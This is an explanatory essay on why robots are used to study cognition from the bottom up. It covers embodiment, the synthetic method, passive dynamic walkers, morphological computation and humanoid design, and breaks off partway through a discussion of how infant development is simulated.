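# Why use robots to study cognition from the bottom up?

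## What is bottom-up study of cognition, and why use robots for it?

Cognition is what minds do, such as perceiving, remembering, recognising, planning and speaking. Cognitive scientists try to explain how a brain and a body produce these abilities, and how a newborn comes to have them. Much of this looks effortless. But an infant reaching for a cup has to pick it out from the table behind it, judge its distance, move a hand to it and close the fingers before it tips over. Some months later, the same child asks for the cup by name or goes to look for it in another room.

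Bottom-up study explains cognition by starting from reflexes, movement and sensation and working towards concepts and language. Some researchers who take this approach build robots with human-like senses and limbs and watch what the robots learn. Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2018) argue for using robots this way in *Robots as powerful allies for the study of embodied cognition*. Matej Hoffmann is a roboticist at the Czech Technical University in Prague, and Rolf Pfeifer supervised his doctorate at the University of Zurich.

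### Symbols first, or movement first

In the second half of the twentieth century, many psychologists and computer scientists studied cognition from the top down. They held that thinking is computation over symbols that stand for things in the world, a view called cognitivism. On this view, the infant's brain holds something like a description (there is a cup, it is on the table, the hand is empty), uses it to work out a plan, and sends the plan to the arm. Engineers built robots that followed the same sequence of sensing, thinking and then acting.

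The scheme did very well at chess because a chess position is discrete and a program has direct access to all of it (Hoffmann and Patni, 2025, *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*). A description of a kitchen table, however, goes out of date when someone moves a cup, and keeping it in step with the world is the frame problem. Explaining what ties the symbol for "cup" to actual cups is the symbol-grounding problem.

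A bottom-up account of the same reach starts without the description. In a very similar example from Hoffmann and Pfeifer, an agent (their word for any human, animal or robot) sees a cup, makes a certain movement and feels the cup in its hand. After enough repetitions, it learns that making this movement when it has this view leads to that feeling. A fuller concept of a cup can grow out of such regularities. But the regularity holds only for that arm, because with a longer forearm or different muscles, the same motor signal would make the hand miss the cup.

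This dependence is called embodiment. The term covers an agent's physical make-up (shape, materials, sensors, actuators) and how it affects behaviour and learning.

The remaining basic terms are easiest to learn by putting a robot in the infant's place. The iCub, a standard robot in this field, is a humanoid with the proportions of a four-year-old child, two cameras for eyes and about 4,000 touch sensors in its skin. Its controller is the program or neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Each independent way the body can move is a degree of freedom. Bending the elbow is one, and the iCub has 53. Reaching uses only some of them, but these usually still allow many arm postures that bring the hand to the same spot, so the controller has to select one. Proprioception is the sense of the position, movement and effort of one's own limbs. It lets people know roughly where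 their hands are with their eyes closed. The iCub's joint-angle sensors give it a version of this sense.

When a robot reaches for a cup, its commands move the arm, the fingers touch the cup, and the cup slides a little. The cameras and skin register the change, and the new readings shape the next commands. Researchers call this closed loop brain-body-environment coupling. Hoffmann and Patni locate the behaviour in the whole loop rather than in the controller alone.

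Hoffmann and Pfeifer go further and hold that embodiment is "constitutive for any form of cognition". A defender of symbolic accounts of cognition can accept everything above about reaching and still deny that mental arithmetic depends much on the body. But the case for robots does not require so strong a claim. If the body shaped only what infants learn in their first year or two, there would still be a great deal to explain, and a program with no body would be poorly suited to studying it.

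### Understanding by building

The synthetic method tests a theory of a mind or behaviour by building a system that works as the theory says. The researcher then watches how the system behaves and revises the theory. *Understanding Intelligence* and similar books also call this "understanding by building". *Computational Grounded Cognition*, a paper that recommends robots to psychologists, sums up the test as "when you build it, does it work?"

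Building a robot is demanding because it requires details that a verbal theory can leave out. Suppose a psychologist holds that infants learn to reach by trying out movements and keeping the ones that bring the hand to the object. Before a robot arm can learn this way, its programmer must decide how big the trial movements are, whether they start at the shoulder or the fingers, and whether closeness is judged by sight, touch or both. The programmer must also decide whether to store a command, a posture or a whole trajectory, and what happens when the object is somewhere new. Hoffmann (2021), in *Learning Body Models*, likewise says that a theory must be explicit, detailed and complete to be tested in a robot. Hoffmann adds that the finished robot often fails to do what its builders expected, and that they then have to revise the theory several times.

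Research on bees shows how robots can test a biological theory. Biologists had proposed that bees steer by optical flow, the streaming of the image across the eye as the animal moves, and that very simple reflex circuits could do the necessary computing. Experiments on living insects were encouraging but could not show that optical flow was enough. *On the Impact of Robotics in Behavioral and Cognitive Sciences* (Oudeyer, 2010) describes robots built with these reflexes. They kept to the middle of corridors of varying width, much as bees do, but failed near surfaces with no visible texture, so the builders had to add a short-term memory. The results supported the claim that optical flow carries enough information but counted against the claim that reflexes alone account for how reliably bees fly.

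Because the robot has to be complete, the engineer must fill some of the gaps in the theory. If the robot then reaches the cup, the success may be partly due to a lucky choice of step size. A failure is just as hard to explain, since the gearbox may be at fault. One precaution is to start small. *Developmental robotics* (Lungarella, Metta and colleagues, 2003) describes the usual practice, in which researchers build a simple but complete system, perhaps with only a few sensors, explore what it does, and add parts only when the behaviour they want requires them.

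### A short history

The method is older than the word "robot". In 1900 the biologist Jacques Loeb argued that moths circle lamps by pure reflex, because light falling on one side of the body activates the muscles on that side more strongly. Few colleagues believed him. Some thought that living things needed a special vital principle, others that even simple animals had a will. In 1912 two engineers, John Hammond Jr. and Benjamin Miessner, connected light sensors to motors on Loeb's principle and built a wheeled "electric dog" that followed lamps along complicated paths. Newspapers said it could think. Oudeyer recounts that Loeb used the machine in a 1918 book to support his theory. The machine showed that a reflex could be enough to produce such behaviour, but not that moths actually work that way.

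Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, had a more general hypothesis, that what a brain can do depends less on the number of its cells than on how richly they connect. In the late 1940s he built two small wheeled machines, Elmer and Elsie, to see what a machine with only two artificial nerve cells could do. *The Design of M. Speculatrix* (Walter, 1953) lists the parts as two receptors, two nerve cells (in practice, vacuum tubes) and two effectors. In the dark, one motor kept turning the front wheel and the light sensor while the other drove slowly, so the "tortoise" wandered in loops. Moderate light stopped the turning and put the drive at full speed, so the machine headed roughly towards the lamp. Strong light started the turning again and made it veer away. A knock on the shell turned the amplifier into an oscillator, and the tortoise pushed and swivelled, without responding to light,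 until it was free.

Walter also worked out what an observer could learn about a creature with just two brain cells, A and B. Watching it can show whether neither cell is active, only one is, or both are active independently, but not whether A is driving B, B is driving A, or each is driving the other. Walter wrote that one has to operate on the system to find that out. Holland, in *The first biologically inspired robots*, reprints the passage and checks Walter's claims against the surviving photographs, with mixed results. Walter had reported that a tortoise in front of a mirror performed a special dance, which might pass for self-recognition in an animal. In the photograph that probably shows this, the tortoise carries a candle far brighter than its headlamp, and its track looks more like that of a machine heading for a reflected light and bumping into the glass.

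Alan Turing knew of Walter's tortoises. The two men belonged to the same dining club for people interested in control and communication in animals and machines, and Nahum writes in *Tortoises and Turing* that the tortoises particularly amused Turing and some Cambridge friends at the Science Museum in August 1951. A year earlier, Turing had suggested a different approach. Instead of writing a program that simulates an adult mind, he asked, "why not rather try to produce one which simulates the child's?" The program would then be educated into an adult mind. Turing pictured the child's brain as a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets.

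Almost nobody pursued Turing's proposal as a research programme for half a century. *What do we learn about development from baby robots?* (Oudeyer, 2017) gives several reasons. Cognitivists expected to program adult intelligence directly, as symbol manipulation, so they saw no need for a machine to develop as a child does. The proposal itself also left out the body and treated the child's mind as a blank notebook. A mind that starts blank cannot cope with the flood of sensation a real organism faces, and learning needs constraints to succeed.

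Interest in the body's role in cognition returned first through thought experiments and then through engineering. In *Vehicles* (1984), Valentino Braitenberg, who had studied the brains of flies and mice for decades, imagined carts with two light sensors wired to two wheels. If each sensor speeds up the wheel on its own side, the cart turns away from a lamp. If the wires are crossed, it turns towards the lamp and charges at it. People who watch such carts start to talk about fear and aggression. The carts were imaginary, as Shalizi notes in *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*, a review of the book, though some later accounts, including Hoffmann and Patni's, say that Braitenberg built them. Very similar machines had existed since the 1940s and 1950s. Braitenberg drew a "law of uphill analysis and downhill synthesis" from the carts, meaning that it is easier to invent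 a mechanism that produces a behaviour than to find out which mechanism nature uses. This is a good reason to build things, but also a reason for caution, because several invented mechanisms may fit the same behaviour.

Rodney Brooks built insect-like robots that had no central description of their surroundings. They were controlled by a hierarchy of layers, all active at once, made of fairly simple links from sensors to motors. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), Brooks concluded that, for simple intelligence at least, explicit models of the world get in the way, and that it is better "to use the world as its own model". For example, a robot that can look at a cup again has less need to remember where it was. At about the same time, engineers showed that a pair of legs with no motor or controller could walk down a gentle slope. Neither result explained how people learn words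 such as "cup". As Hoffmann and Pfeifer acknowledge, purely reactive machines cannot learn from experience or predict.

Developmental robotics, the field that models infant development in robots and simulated bodies, took shape around 2000 in response to that limit. An early international workshop was held at Michigan State University in April 2000, and by 2003 there was enough work for Lungarella and colleagues to write a long survey. They called the move from building to developing a small step. Development runs from simple to complex, so it suits a method that builds in the same order. They also noted that scientists wanted to test models of development while engineers wanted better robots, and both motives have persisted. *Physical AI* (2026) still describes the field in both ways, and adds that engineers may use mechanisms from infancy without reproducing its timetable.

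Bottom-up work with robots now extends well beyond reflexes. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), robots learned to connect commands with actions. For some robots, the experimenters swapped two of the command-action pairings, so the robots had to learn exceptions to a rule. Those robots were more likely than the others to improve, get worse and then improve again, a U-shaped pattern also seen in children learning irregular verbs. The paper acknowledges that the experiment was simplified, since the commands and feedback came only from outside, whereas a child and a parent respond to each other.

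Many recent robots instead run on large language and vision models. Their builders call this embodied AI, but Hoffmann and Patni find the embodiment weak. Most of the competence comes from a very large controller trained on other people's data, and the body contributes little. Such a robot may well hand over a cup on request, but a developmental scientist can learn little from it about how an infant comes to do the same.

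### The argument for robots

In the conclusion of their chapter Hoffmann and Pfeifer put their case into a single long sentence. Written out as an argument, it has three premises:

1. A robot can have sensorimotor capacities akin to those of humans.
2. Researchers can emulate growth and development in the robot.
3. Researchers have easy access to all of the robot's internal variables (motor commands, sensor readings, the activity of network units) and can analyse them quantitatively.

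Conclusion: robots that combine these properties are a very powerful tool for understanding cognition.

Hoffmann and Pfeifer heavily qualify the first premise, which connects the machine to people. None of their robots has pain sensors, sweat glands or a bloodstream, and they say that every humanoid is an abstraction from the human body. To support the second premise, they cite a simulated fetus in which experimenters changed the distribution of touch receptors, something nobody could do to a real one. For the third, they cite their own studies of a four-legged robot, in which they used a statistic called transfer entropy to measure how strongly motor commands affect particular sensors.

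Hoffmann and Pfeifer praise robots because a physical machine has no reality gap, the difference between how a body behaves in a simulator and how it behaves in the physical world. Yet their main example of an otherwise impossible experiment is a fetus simulated in software. Either the physical robot matters less than they say, or the example supports their argument less than they think.

The other difficulty is that the three premises don't establish the conclusion about human cognition, since they could all be true of a machine that learns in a thoroughly unhuman way. Hoffmann and Pfeifer bridge this gap by assuming that a robot's concepts will differ from ours but the underlying principles will be the same "at a certain level of abstraction". They do not say how to identify that level, or how to notice if the principles differ after all.

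### What the other methods lack

Robots do not have to be perfect to be worth using. They have to offer something that the established methods do not.

Watching infants is the oldest of those methods, and nothing can replace it, because the theories are about infants. López, Kanazawa and colleagues (2026) describe its practical limits in *Simulating Infant First-Person Sensorimotor Experience via Motion Retargeting from Babies to Humanoids*. Infants cannot follow the structured tasks that psychologists give to older children. Software can now track about twenty points on an infant's body in ordinary video, but only from the outside. A camera on the infant's head records something closer to what the infant sees, but it is too intrusive to use often over months. None of these methods records what the infant feels, such as the touch of a hand landing on a knee.

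López and colleagues' remedy combines robots with observation. They filmed a six-month-old for just under two minutes, reconstructed the movements in three dimensions and replayed them on the iCub and on two simulated infants, MIMo and EMFANT, while recording what the artificial skin, joints and eyes registered. MIMo, whose body they could resize to fit, followed the 66-centimetre infant's movements with an average error of 4.6 millimetres. The overall pattern of touch, proprioception and vision was less consistent between the bodies, with correlations of only about 0.4. That is clearly better than the values below 0.2 from shuffled data, but it means that the reconstructed experience depends a good deal on which artificial body is used.

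Brain imaging and neural recording measure activity inside the brain, but they restrict movement. A person in a scanner has to lie still and cannot walk over to a table and pick up a cup, which is why Hoffmann and Pfeifer want to study whole behaving systems instead of "passive subjects in brain scanners". Recordings are also difficult to obtain from infants. *Bayesian Action&Perception* raises a deeper problem for the study of touch: even in trained adults, neural activity probably depends on the subject's entire past experience and on whatever hypothesis the subject is testing at that moment. An experimenter can neither control nor measure these in a person, but can look up both in a robot's logs if they were kept.

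Animal experiments allow interventions that no one would attempt on a child. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in darkness and then gave them visual experience in pairs. One kitten walked about while the other rode in a small trolley driven by the first one's movements, so that both received similar visual stimulation. Only the walkers later placed their paws by sight, avoided an apparent drop and blinked at approaching objects. Hoffmann and Patni point out that the passive kitten had no access to the active kitten's motor commands. It lacked both the choice of movement and the signal that normally accompanies movement, so we cannot tell from the experiment which lack caused the impairment. Researchers could separate the two with robots by feeding a passive machine the recorded motor commands of an active one.

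Oudeyer observes that no two animals, even twins, have exactly the same body or brain, so researchers cannot hold one constant while changing the other. Robot builders do this routinely. In one experiment, they gave two groups of small wheeled robots, called Didabots, the same obstacle-avoiding controller but mounted the two sensors on the "nose" in one group and on the "cheeks" in the other. Among scattered cubes, the first group avoided obstacles. The second group could not detect a cube straight ahead, so each robot pushed it along until another cube triggered a side sensor, then turned away and left the two together. Over time, the cubes formed heaps. The robots appeared to be tidying up, although their controller contained no instructions for tidying. Lungarella and colleagues remark that researchers can also deliberately damage a robot's sensors or network without raising an ethical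 problem, and that doing so may give some insight into disease.

The remaining alternative is a computer model of the brain that has no body. Such models match robots on access, since the modeller can read out every unit, but they don't behave. A number in the model's output means "reach left" only because the modeller has decided that it does. When the same network drives an arm, the modeller can see whether the arm reaches the cup. *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* says a main advantage of robots is that researchers can study them as behaving systems without having to interpret the inputs and outputs. Modellers who leave out the body also prejudge a question that divides the field. Hoffmann notes that a modeller with only a computer can hardly avoid assuming that the brain contains a map of the body, whereas a robot can sometimes use the body itself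 instead of a map.

*System-level brain modeling* also objects that simulations struggle to reproduce the richness of texture, mass, light and shade in the physical world. This objection applies to simulated bodies as well. A simulated infant can reach for a simulated cup and miss, so it has behaviour in the required sense, but the programmer sets the cup's weight and slipperiness.

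## What does the body contribute, and how human-like must a robot's be?

To grasp a cup, a hand has to fit its fingers to the cup's shape. Many robots calculate the points of contact beforehand. *The Implications of Embodiment for Behavior and Cognition* (Hoffmann and Pfeifer, 2012) describes a robotic hand that doesn't need this calculation. Its controller sends the same "close" command whatever the object. The hand's elastic tendons and soft fingertips give way where they meet resistance, so its grip adapts to each object. The paper also describes a gripper made from a bag of ground coffee. The bag moulds itself to the object, then a pump draws out the air and the grains jam together. This gripper can lift a raw egg or a steel spring, but not a thin disk.

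Skin can help with the sense of touch in a similar way. A robot with flat silicone skin over a pressure sensor does not detect an object sliding across it. If the skin has ridges, the sliding object produces regular pulses, at a rate equal to its speed divided by the distance between ridges. With ridges 4 millimetres apart, a cup slipping at 40 millimetres per second produces ten pulses a second. In principle, a single sensor is then enough to measure the slip.

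Hoffmann and Pfeifer call this morphological computation, meaning that shape and material take over a job normally attributed to the brain or the controller. "Computation" is a loose term for what coffee grounds do. But a good way to find out how much a body contributes is to simplify the controller and see what the machine can still do. In research on walking, engineers removed the controller altogether.

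### Walking without a controller

Tad McGeer, an engineer at Simon Fraser University, became interested in a two-legged toy that waddles down a ramp with no motor. *Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) compares his approach to that of the Wright brothers, who mastered gliders before adding an engine. McGeer likewise wanted to know what a pair of legs does by itself before adding power.

The explanation starts with a wagon wheel that has lost its rim and rolls on the ends of its spokes. Each time a new spoke hits the ground, the wheel loses some speed. Its angular momentum about the point of impact stays the same, which gives

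speed after impact ÷ speed before impact = (cos 2α + r²) ÷ (1 + r²)

Here 2α is the angle between neighbouring spokes, and r measures how far the wheel's mass lies from the hub, as a fraction of the spoke's length. For α = 0.3 radians, which is typical of human walking, and r = 0.5, the ratio is 0.86. Such a wheel soon stops on level ground, but on a slope it gains energy by dropping a little with every step.

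Suppose the wheel has energy E just after an impact and gains G by the time the next spoke lands. The next impact leaves it with 0.86², or 74%, of the total:

next E = 0.74 × (E + G)

As long as the wheel has enough energy to get over the next spoke, E settles at about 2.8 times G. A wheel moving too fast loses more energy at each impact than the slope gives back, and one moving too slowly loses less, so the error in its energy shrinks by about a quarter per step. This happens even though nothing in the wheel measures its speed.

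McGeer then imagined keeping only two spokes, each with a piece of rim for a foot, and joining them at a hip. One leg rolls forward over its foot while the other swings from the hip like a pendulum. If the stride suits the speed, the swinging foot lands just as the standing leg has rolled to the end of its own foot. A step takes about 0.65 of the pendulum's period, whether the stride is long or short, so the legs' length and weight distribution set the rhythm, along with gravity. McGeer notes that astronauts on the Moon could walk at only about 40% of their normal speed, so they hopped instead.

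The test machine had stiff legs about half a metre long. A centre leg alternated with a pair of outer legs, as when a person walks on crutches, which stopped the machine from falling sideways. On a slope of 2.5% it walked at 0.46 metres per second. Stiff legs scrape the ground in mid-swing, so switches in the soles triggered small battery-powered motors to lift the feet, according to McGeer's 1988 report of the same title. Later accounts, including Hoffmann and Pfeifer's, describe McGeer's walker as having no motors, sensors or electronics, which isn't quite true of this first machine. The motors were far too weak to drive it forward, but they used about 3 joules per step, while the walking itself dissipated only about 0.2. In the best early trial, the machine managed four footfalls before a lifting mechanism failed.

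McGeer then showed that legs with knees also settle into a natural gait on a slope, and that they don't need the motors because the swinging knee bends by itself to clear the ground. *A Three-Dimensional Passive-Dynamic Walking Robot with Two Legs and Knees* (Collins, Wisse and Ruina, 2001) describes a later machine that looked much like a person. It stood 85 centimetres tall and walked down a 3.1-degree slope at about half a metre per second, using 1.3 watts supplied by gravity. With only two legs, it tended to twist as each leg swung forward. The builders reduced this by attaching each arm to the opposite leg, so that the arm's swing cancelled most of the twist. They found this solution by tinkering, because impacts, rolling and the scrubbing of feet on the ground were too hard to model in a full simulation. That difficulty is a point in favour of physical machines.

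All these walkers needed a slope, which left their relevance to people walking on level ground open to doubt. *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) describes robots that walk on level ground, powered by small motors or air-powered actuators instead of gravity. The robot at Cornell University sensed only contact with the ground, and its controller did little more than make one ankle push off when the other foot landed. A second robot, at Delft, was equally simple but was powered at the hip.

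Dividing the energy a walker uses by its weight times the distance it travels gives a figure that can be compared across walkers of different sizes. This figure was about 0.2 for both the Cornell robot and a person. It was an estimated 3.2 for Honda's humanoid Asimo, which controlled the angle of every joint at all times. Unlike the Cornell robot, however, Asimo could climb stairs.

The result shows that steady walking on the flat can need very little control. It doesn't establish whether people walk this way, since a robot and a person may use the same amount of energy for different reasons. The Cornell team found one difference in the timing of the push-off. In theory, pushing off just before the other heel lands takes about a quarter of the energy of pushing off just after. The robot's simple controller could not time the early push reliably, but people seem to avoid this problem by overlapping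 the push with the landing.

### Recovering without noticing

The rimless wheel's return to its steady speed is an example of self-stabilisation, in which a mechanical system corrects a disturbance without sensing it. Mathematicians call the steady gait an attracting limit cycle, a repeating pattern of motion that nearby motions converge on.

Hoffmann and Pfeifer illustrate this with a one-legged hopping robot. A motor swings its hip in a fixed rhythm, and its lower leg hangs from a free knee and a spring. When the ground suddenly changes height in a simulation of the robot, the leg lands at a different angle for the next few hops and then returns to the old angle, while the motor carries on exactly as before.

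Insects also use mechanical connections to coordinate their legs. When one leg pushes the body forward, the joints of all the other legs on the ground bend or stretch. Angle sensors in those joints register the change, so each leg's local circuit can detect the push without a message from a central controller. Here the body supplements the nervous system rather than replacing it, which is probably the more common arrangement in animals.

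Passive walkers can stabilise themselves only against small disturbances. McGeer calculated that many tolerate an error of only a few percent in the starting speed of the standing leg. A typical walker could withstand a push about a quarter as strong as the one needed to topple a similar machine standing still with its legs locked. Recovering from a stronger push would require sensing it and responding with active control, as a child does after tripping over a toy.

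### An eye that does trigonometry

The arrangement of an eye can also do part of the work of seeing, although the body's role looks harder to show here because seeing seems to be all processing.

A fly travelling in a straight line sees objects at its side sweep past, while objects near its line of travel hardly seem to move. This effect is called motion parallax. If the fly moves at speed v, and an object lies at distance d and at an angle θ from the direction of travel, the object's image moves across the eye at an angular speed of

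(v ÷ d) × sin θ

To an observer travelling at 1 metre per second, an object 1 metre away appears to move at 57 degrees per second when it is directly to the side. This falls to 29 degrees per second when the object is 30 degrees from the line of travel, and to 10 when it is 10 degrees from it.

An insect's motion detectors compare neighbouring facets of the eye. In a simple version, the detector measures the delay between an edge crossing one facet's line of sight and crossing the next. With evenly spaced facets, the same delay would mean a different distance in every direction, and each detector would need its own correction. Nicolas Franceschini and colleagues found that a housefly's facets are packed more densely towards the front. Suppose, as an idealisation, that the spacing is k × sin θ, where k is a constant. Then

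delay = spacing ÷ angular speed = (k × sin θ) ÷ ((v ÷ d) × sin θ) = k × d ÷ v

The delay between neighbouring facets no longer depends on the viewing angle. For example, facets 5.7 degrees apart at the side, 2.9 degrees apart at 30 degrees from the direction of travel and 1 degree apart at 10 degrees all give a delay of a tenth of a second for an object 1 metre away. The same circuit can therefore be copied across the whole eye and treat any shorter delay as a warning. Franceschini's group built a robot with such an eye, and Hoffmann and Pfeifer report that it avoided obstacles with little computation.

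That robot copied the fly's spacing, but in *Evolving the morphology of a compound eye on a robot*, Lichtensteiger and Eggenberger (1999) let the spacing change. Their robot had 16 light sensors that it could turn to different angles. They kept its neural network fixed and searched for sensor positions that let the robot judge a critical distance to obstacles. For the search they used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the more successful designs. In this line of experiments, the sensors ended up closer together at the front, as in the fly. The experiment is persuasive because the network never changed, so any improvement had to come from the eye.

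The cancellation works only in straight flight, because turning adds the same angular speed to the image of every object, near or far. The eye's spacing saves computation during flight, but finding that spacing took a long search, through evolution in the fly and many trials in the robot.

Keeping the network fixed also leaves open what happens when eye and brain can both change, as they do in nature. *What if Eye...?* (2025) studies this in purely simulated agents, whose eye shape, optics and neural processing all evolve while the agents learn to behave.

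### Three claims about bodies and minds

Flies and ramp walkers do little thinking, so how do they bear on human cognition? This is hard to answer partly because researchers use "embodiment" to mean different things. *A Developmental Framework for Embodiment Research* (Lux, Non and colleagues, 2021) found that some fields use it for the body's role in a perception or action as it happens, while others use it for the lasting biological traces of experiences such as childhood poverty. Even researchers who use the first meaning blur three claims: that the body affects cognition, that it shapes what an agent can learn, and that it is constitutive of cognition, meaning part of what cognition is.

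It is hard to doubt that the body affects cognition in some way, since a fever makes arithmetic harder. *Computational Grounded Cognition* lists more surprising cases. People asked for random numbers tend to produce smaller ones when they turn their heads to the left and larger ones when they turn to the right. In another experiment, researchers noted the eye movements of people who were about to solve a difficult puzzle. When they induced the same movements in new participants, twice as many solved it. The paper also cites a finding that people respond faster when the movement they make to answer matches an action described in a sentence, but a 2022 replication by 18 laboratories found essentially no effect.

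A stronger claim is that the body shapes what an agent can learn, and robots are particularly good for testing it. The third powered walker that Collins and colleagues describe, built at MIT, had to learn its own control. Its program had 35 adjustable numbers. At each step the robot changed them slightly at random, measured whether its gait became steadier, and adjusted them accordingly. It usually learned to walk in about ten minutes, or 600 steps, without practice in simulation. Earlier learning robots had needed either a prohibitive number of simulated trials or ready-made movements. The builders attribute the speed to the body, because with every motor at zero the robot already had the shape of a machine that walks down ramps, so it only had to refine a gait that nearly worked. A stricter test would run the same learning program on legs with a worse weight distribution.

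Something similar may happen when children learn words. If a parent says "cup" at a cluttered table, the child has to work out which object the word refers to. Chen Yu and Linda Smith found that young children's hand, head and eye movements help keep one object in view and reduce competition from the others. Pfeifer and Christian Scheier found that wheeled robots could reliably tell large cylinders from small ones only when their movements were coordinated with what they sensed. In both cases, the body improves the data that the brain or controller learns from.

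A still stronger claim is that the body is constitutive of cognition, meaning that it is part of the cognitive process itself. *Computational Grounded Cognition* says, for instance, that emotional states are a necessary part of categorising things, rather than just an influence on it. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that arguments for such claims often commit what they call the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to infer that something is part of a process because the process depends closely on it. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms up, but the room is not part of the bending. Similarly, a fly's facets may supply its brain with unusually convenient signals without being part of its visual processing.

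Andy Clark, another philosopher, replied that coupling alone was never supposed to be enough, and that a part counts because of its role in the larger system. A single neuron doesn't think either, but it is still part of a thinking system. The same reasoning applies to the fly's eye. If the facets were evenly spaced, the brain would have to correct each signal for its angle. Most people would count that correction as part of seeing, so it seems arbitrary to exclude the spacing when it does the same job.

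Adams and Aizawa respond by asking for a criterion for what makes a process cognitive. They think a cognitive process must involve representations whose meaning doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. A neural correction might meet that standard, but the spacing of facets presumably would not. The two sides can agree about everything the fly does and still disagree about what to call it, so swapping one eye for another will show which job the eye does but cannot settle whether that job is cognitive.

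### Minds made from text

Hoffmann and Pfeifer's own position, that the body is constitutive of "any form of cognition", is easier to challenge, since a single thinker without a body would refute it. The obvious candidates are large language models, which learn mainly from text, have no limbs, and do much of what people ordinarily call cognition, including mathematics. A defender of this view can deny that this is cognition, but then has to explain what is missing other than a body.

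A 2025 study by Xu, Peng and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour*, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, examined what language models might be missing by comparing their ratings of about 4,400 words with people's. Some ratings covered qualities such as how pleasant a word's meaning is. Others covered how much people experience the thing through the senses, or by acting with a particular part of the body, such as the hand or foot. The models came closest to people on the qualities least related to sensing or moving, did worse on the senses, and did worst on action. Models that had also learned from images were closer to people on the visual qualities.

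This pattern is roughly what one would expect if bodies shape what agents learn. A model can learn a lot from text about whether people like cups, but less about how it feels to lift one. The improvement from images strengthens the case because it appears where visual experience is relevant. It also suggests that training on a robot arm's records should help with words for things people do with their hands, and much less with words like "kick".

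The study leaves open whether text could ever make up the difference. It tested models such as GPT-4, which are old by the standards of late 2026, and rating a word is a narrow test of understanding it. The models' successes are also ambiguous. People with bodies wrote the text, so a model may be drawing on their sensorimotor experience secondhand. That would explain how a system without a body can produce so much accurate information about cups, but it would also mean that a learner can acquire much of this knowledge without a body of its own. Infants cannot learn from text, however, so they have to start by handling objects.

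### How close must the copy be?

If bodies shape learning, a robot used to study people should presumably have a body like ours. Hoffmann and Pfeifer agree that its shape, sensors, materials and actuators should be as human as possible. But no one can copy everything, and builders of humanoids have made very different choices about what to copy.

| Robot | What it copies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
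| iCub | A small child's size and proportions; 53 degrees of freedom, 18 of them in the hands; mobile eyes; over 4,000 touch sensors | Muscles (electric motors do their work); growth |
| Kenshiro | A body driven by 160 artificial muscles: 76 in the trunk, 50 in the legs, 22 in the neck and 12 in the shoulder | The rich sensing it would need to learn from its own movements |
| Roboy | A body driven by 48 artificial muscles, with eight for each shoulder | The shoulder blade |

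The table describes the robots as they were in about 2018. Whether a robot has motors at its joints or artificial muscles affects what it has to learn. An engineer can set the angle of a motorized joint directly. Muscles can only pull, and eight of them acting on one shoulder can hold the arm in the same position in many ways. Hoffmann and Pfeifer say that nobody can sensibly program muscle control by hand, so the robot has to learn it, as an infant does. A researcher studying how infants gain control of their muscles would prefer Kenshiro, while one studying how they discover their bodies by touch would choose the iCub. The android Erica looks far more human than either, but has few artificial muscles and little sense of touch. It suits research on conversation.

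Kenshiro's makers at the University of Tokyo followed it with Kengoro, which cools its motors by letting water seep out through its metal skeleton, a rough equivalent of sweating. The Italian Institute of Technology, which built the iCub, later built the taller iCub3, which a remote operator can use as a substitute body, and ergoCub, which is intended to work alongside people. Roboy's developers also turned to remotely operated robots. These machines may be more useful than the original iCub, but they are less like children. Size alone affects walking, since by McGeer's scaling rule legs half as long take steps about 1.4 times as quickly.

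Hoffmann and Pfeifer answer worries about missing parts by arguing that every scientific model leaves things out, and that this is how models explain anything. A robot that uses the word "glass" will connect it with sensations very unlike ours. But if it can recognise a glass, fill it and hand it to someone, they think it makes sense to say that it has the concept. They expect it to share these principles with us: it explores with its own senses and limbs, learns how its movements change its sensations, and links the senses by strengthening connections between units that are active together.

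This reply is in some tension with their claim that the body is constitutive of cognition. The more the body's details matter, the less we can learn about people from a robot with different details. When one infant's movements were replayed on several artificial bodies, the resulting sensations were only loosely similar, which suggests that the details matter quite a lot. The shared principles are also so general that they would apply equally well to a rat, and it is hard to imagine a learning robot that violated them.

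A principle can be refuted only if it is more specific and its supporters say in advance which details of the body should not matter. Researchers can then vary those details. McGeer found that passive walking still works after large changes in foot size, but even slight friction in the hip can stop it, so it would be wrong to leave out hip friction as an unimportant detail. Shifting the legs' weight by a few millimetres also has a noticeable effect. McGeer used ball bearings in the hip and admitted that bone and cartilage might not be as good, although moving the legs' weight backward could compensate.

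The other test is to measure the same quantity in people, which McGeer also did by standing on a ledge, letting one leg dangle and timing its swing. A full swing took about 1.4 seconds. If a walking leg were a free pendulum, each step should have taken about 0.65 of that, or 0.9 seconds, but McGeer's actual steps took 0.50 to 0.55 seconds. McGeer calculated that a walker with knees and one-metre legs would still take about 0.85 seconds per step in its stable gait. People evidently do something to bring the leg forward faster, so passive swinging explains less of human walking than the matching energy figures suggest.

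## How is development simulated in an artificial body?

A newborn held upright makes stepping movements. The stepping disappears within about three months, although the same baby still kicks in much the same pattern when lying on its back, and does so more and more often. Several researchers thought that maturing areas of the brain's cortex might suppress a primitive reflex. But the psychologist Esther Thelen noticed that chubby babies and those who gained weight fastest stopped stepping first, which suggested that their legs had become too heavy for their muscles.

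*Moving Toward a Grand Theory of Development* (Spencer, Clearfield and colleagues, 2006) describes how Thelen's group tested this idea. They fastened small weights to the legs of two-month-olds, about as much as the babies would gain in the next month, and the babies stepped less. They also lowered older babies, whose stepping had begun to fade, into chest-deep water. The water supported part of the legs' weight, and the babies immediately stepped more. The brain may still play a part, but researchers who studied only the nervous system would have missed the effect of leg weight.

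What a baby can do at one age also affects what it learns next. *The dynamic lift of developmental process* (Smith and Breazeal, 2007) describes an experiment in which infants of two to five months wore Velcro-covered mittens that let them pick up toys just by swiping at them. After two weeks, they looked at objects more and aimed their swipes better than other infants, even with the mittens off. Another experiment used a hiding game devised by Jean Piaget, in which an adult hides a toy several times in one place and then, in full view, in a second place. Infants under twelve months usually reach for the first place. Babies who could move about early because researchers had put them in wheeled walkers reached for the second place months sooner, probably because moving about and finding the toy both require telling places apart.

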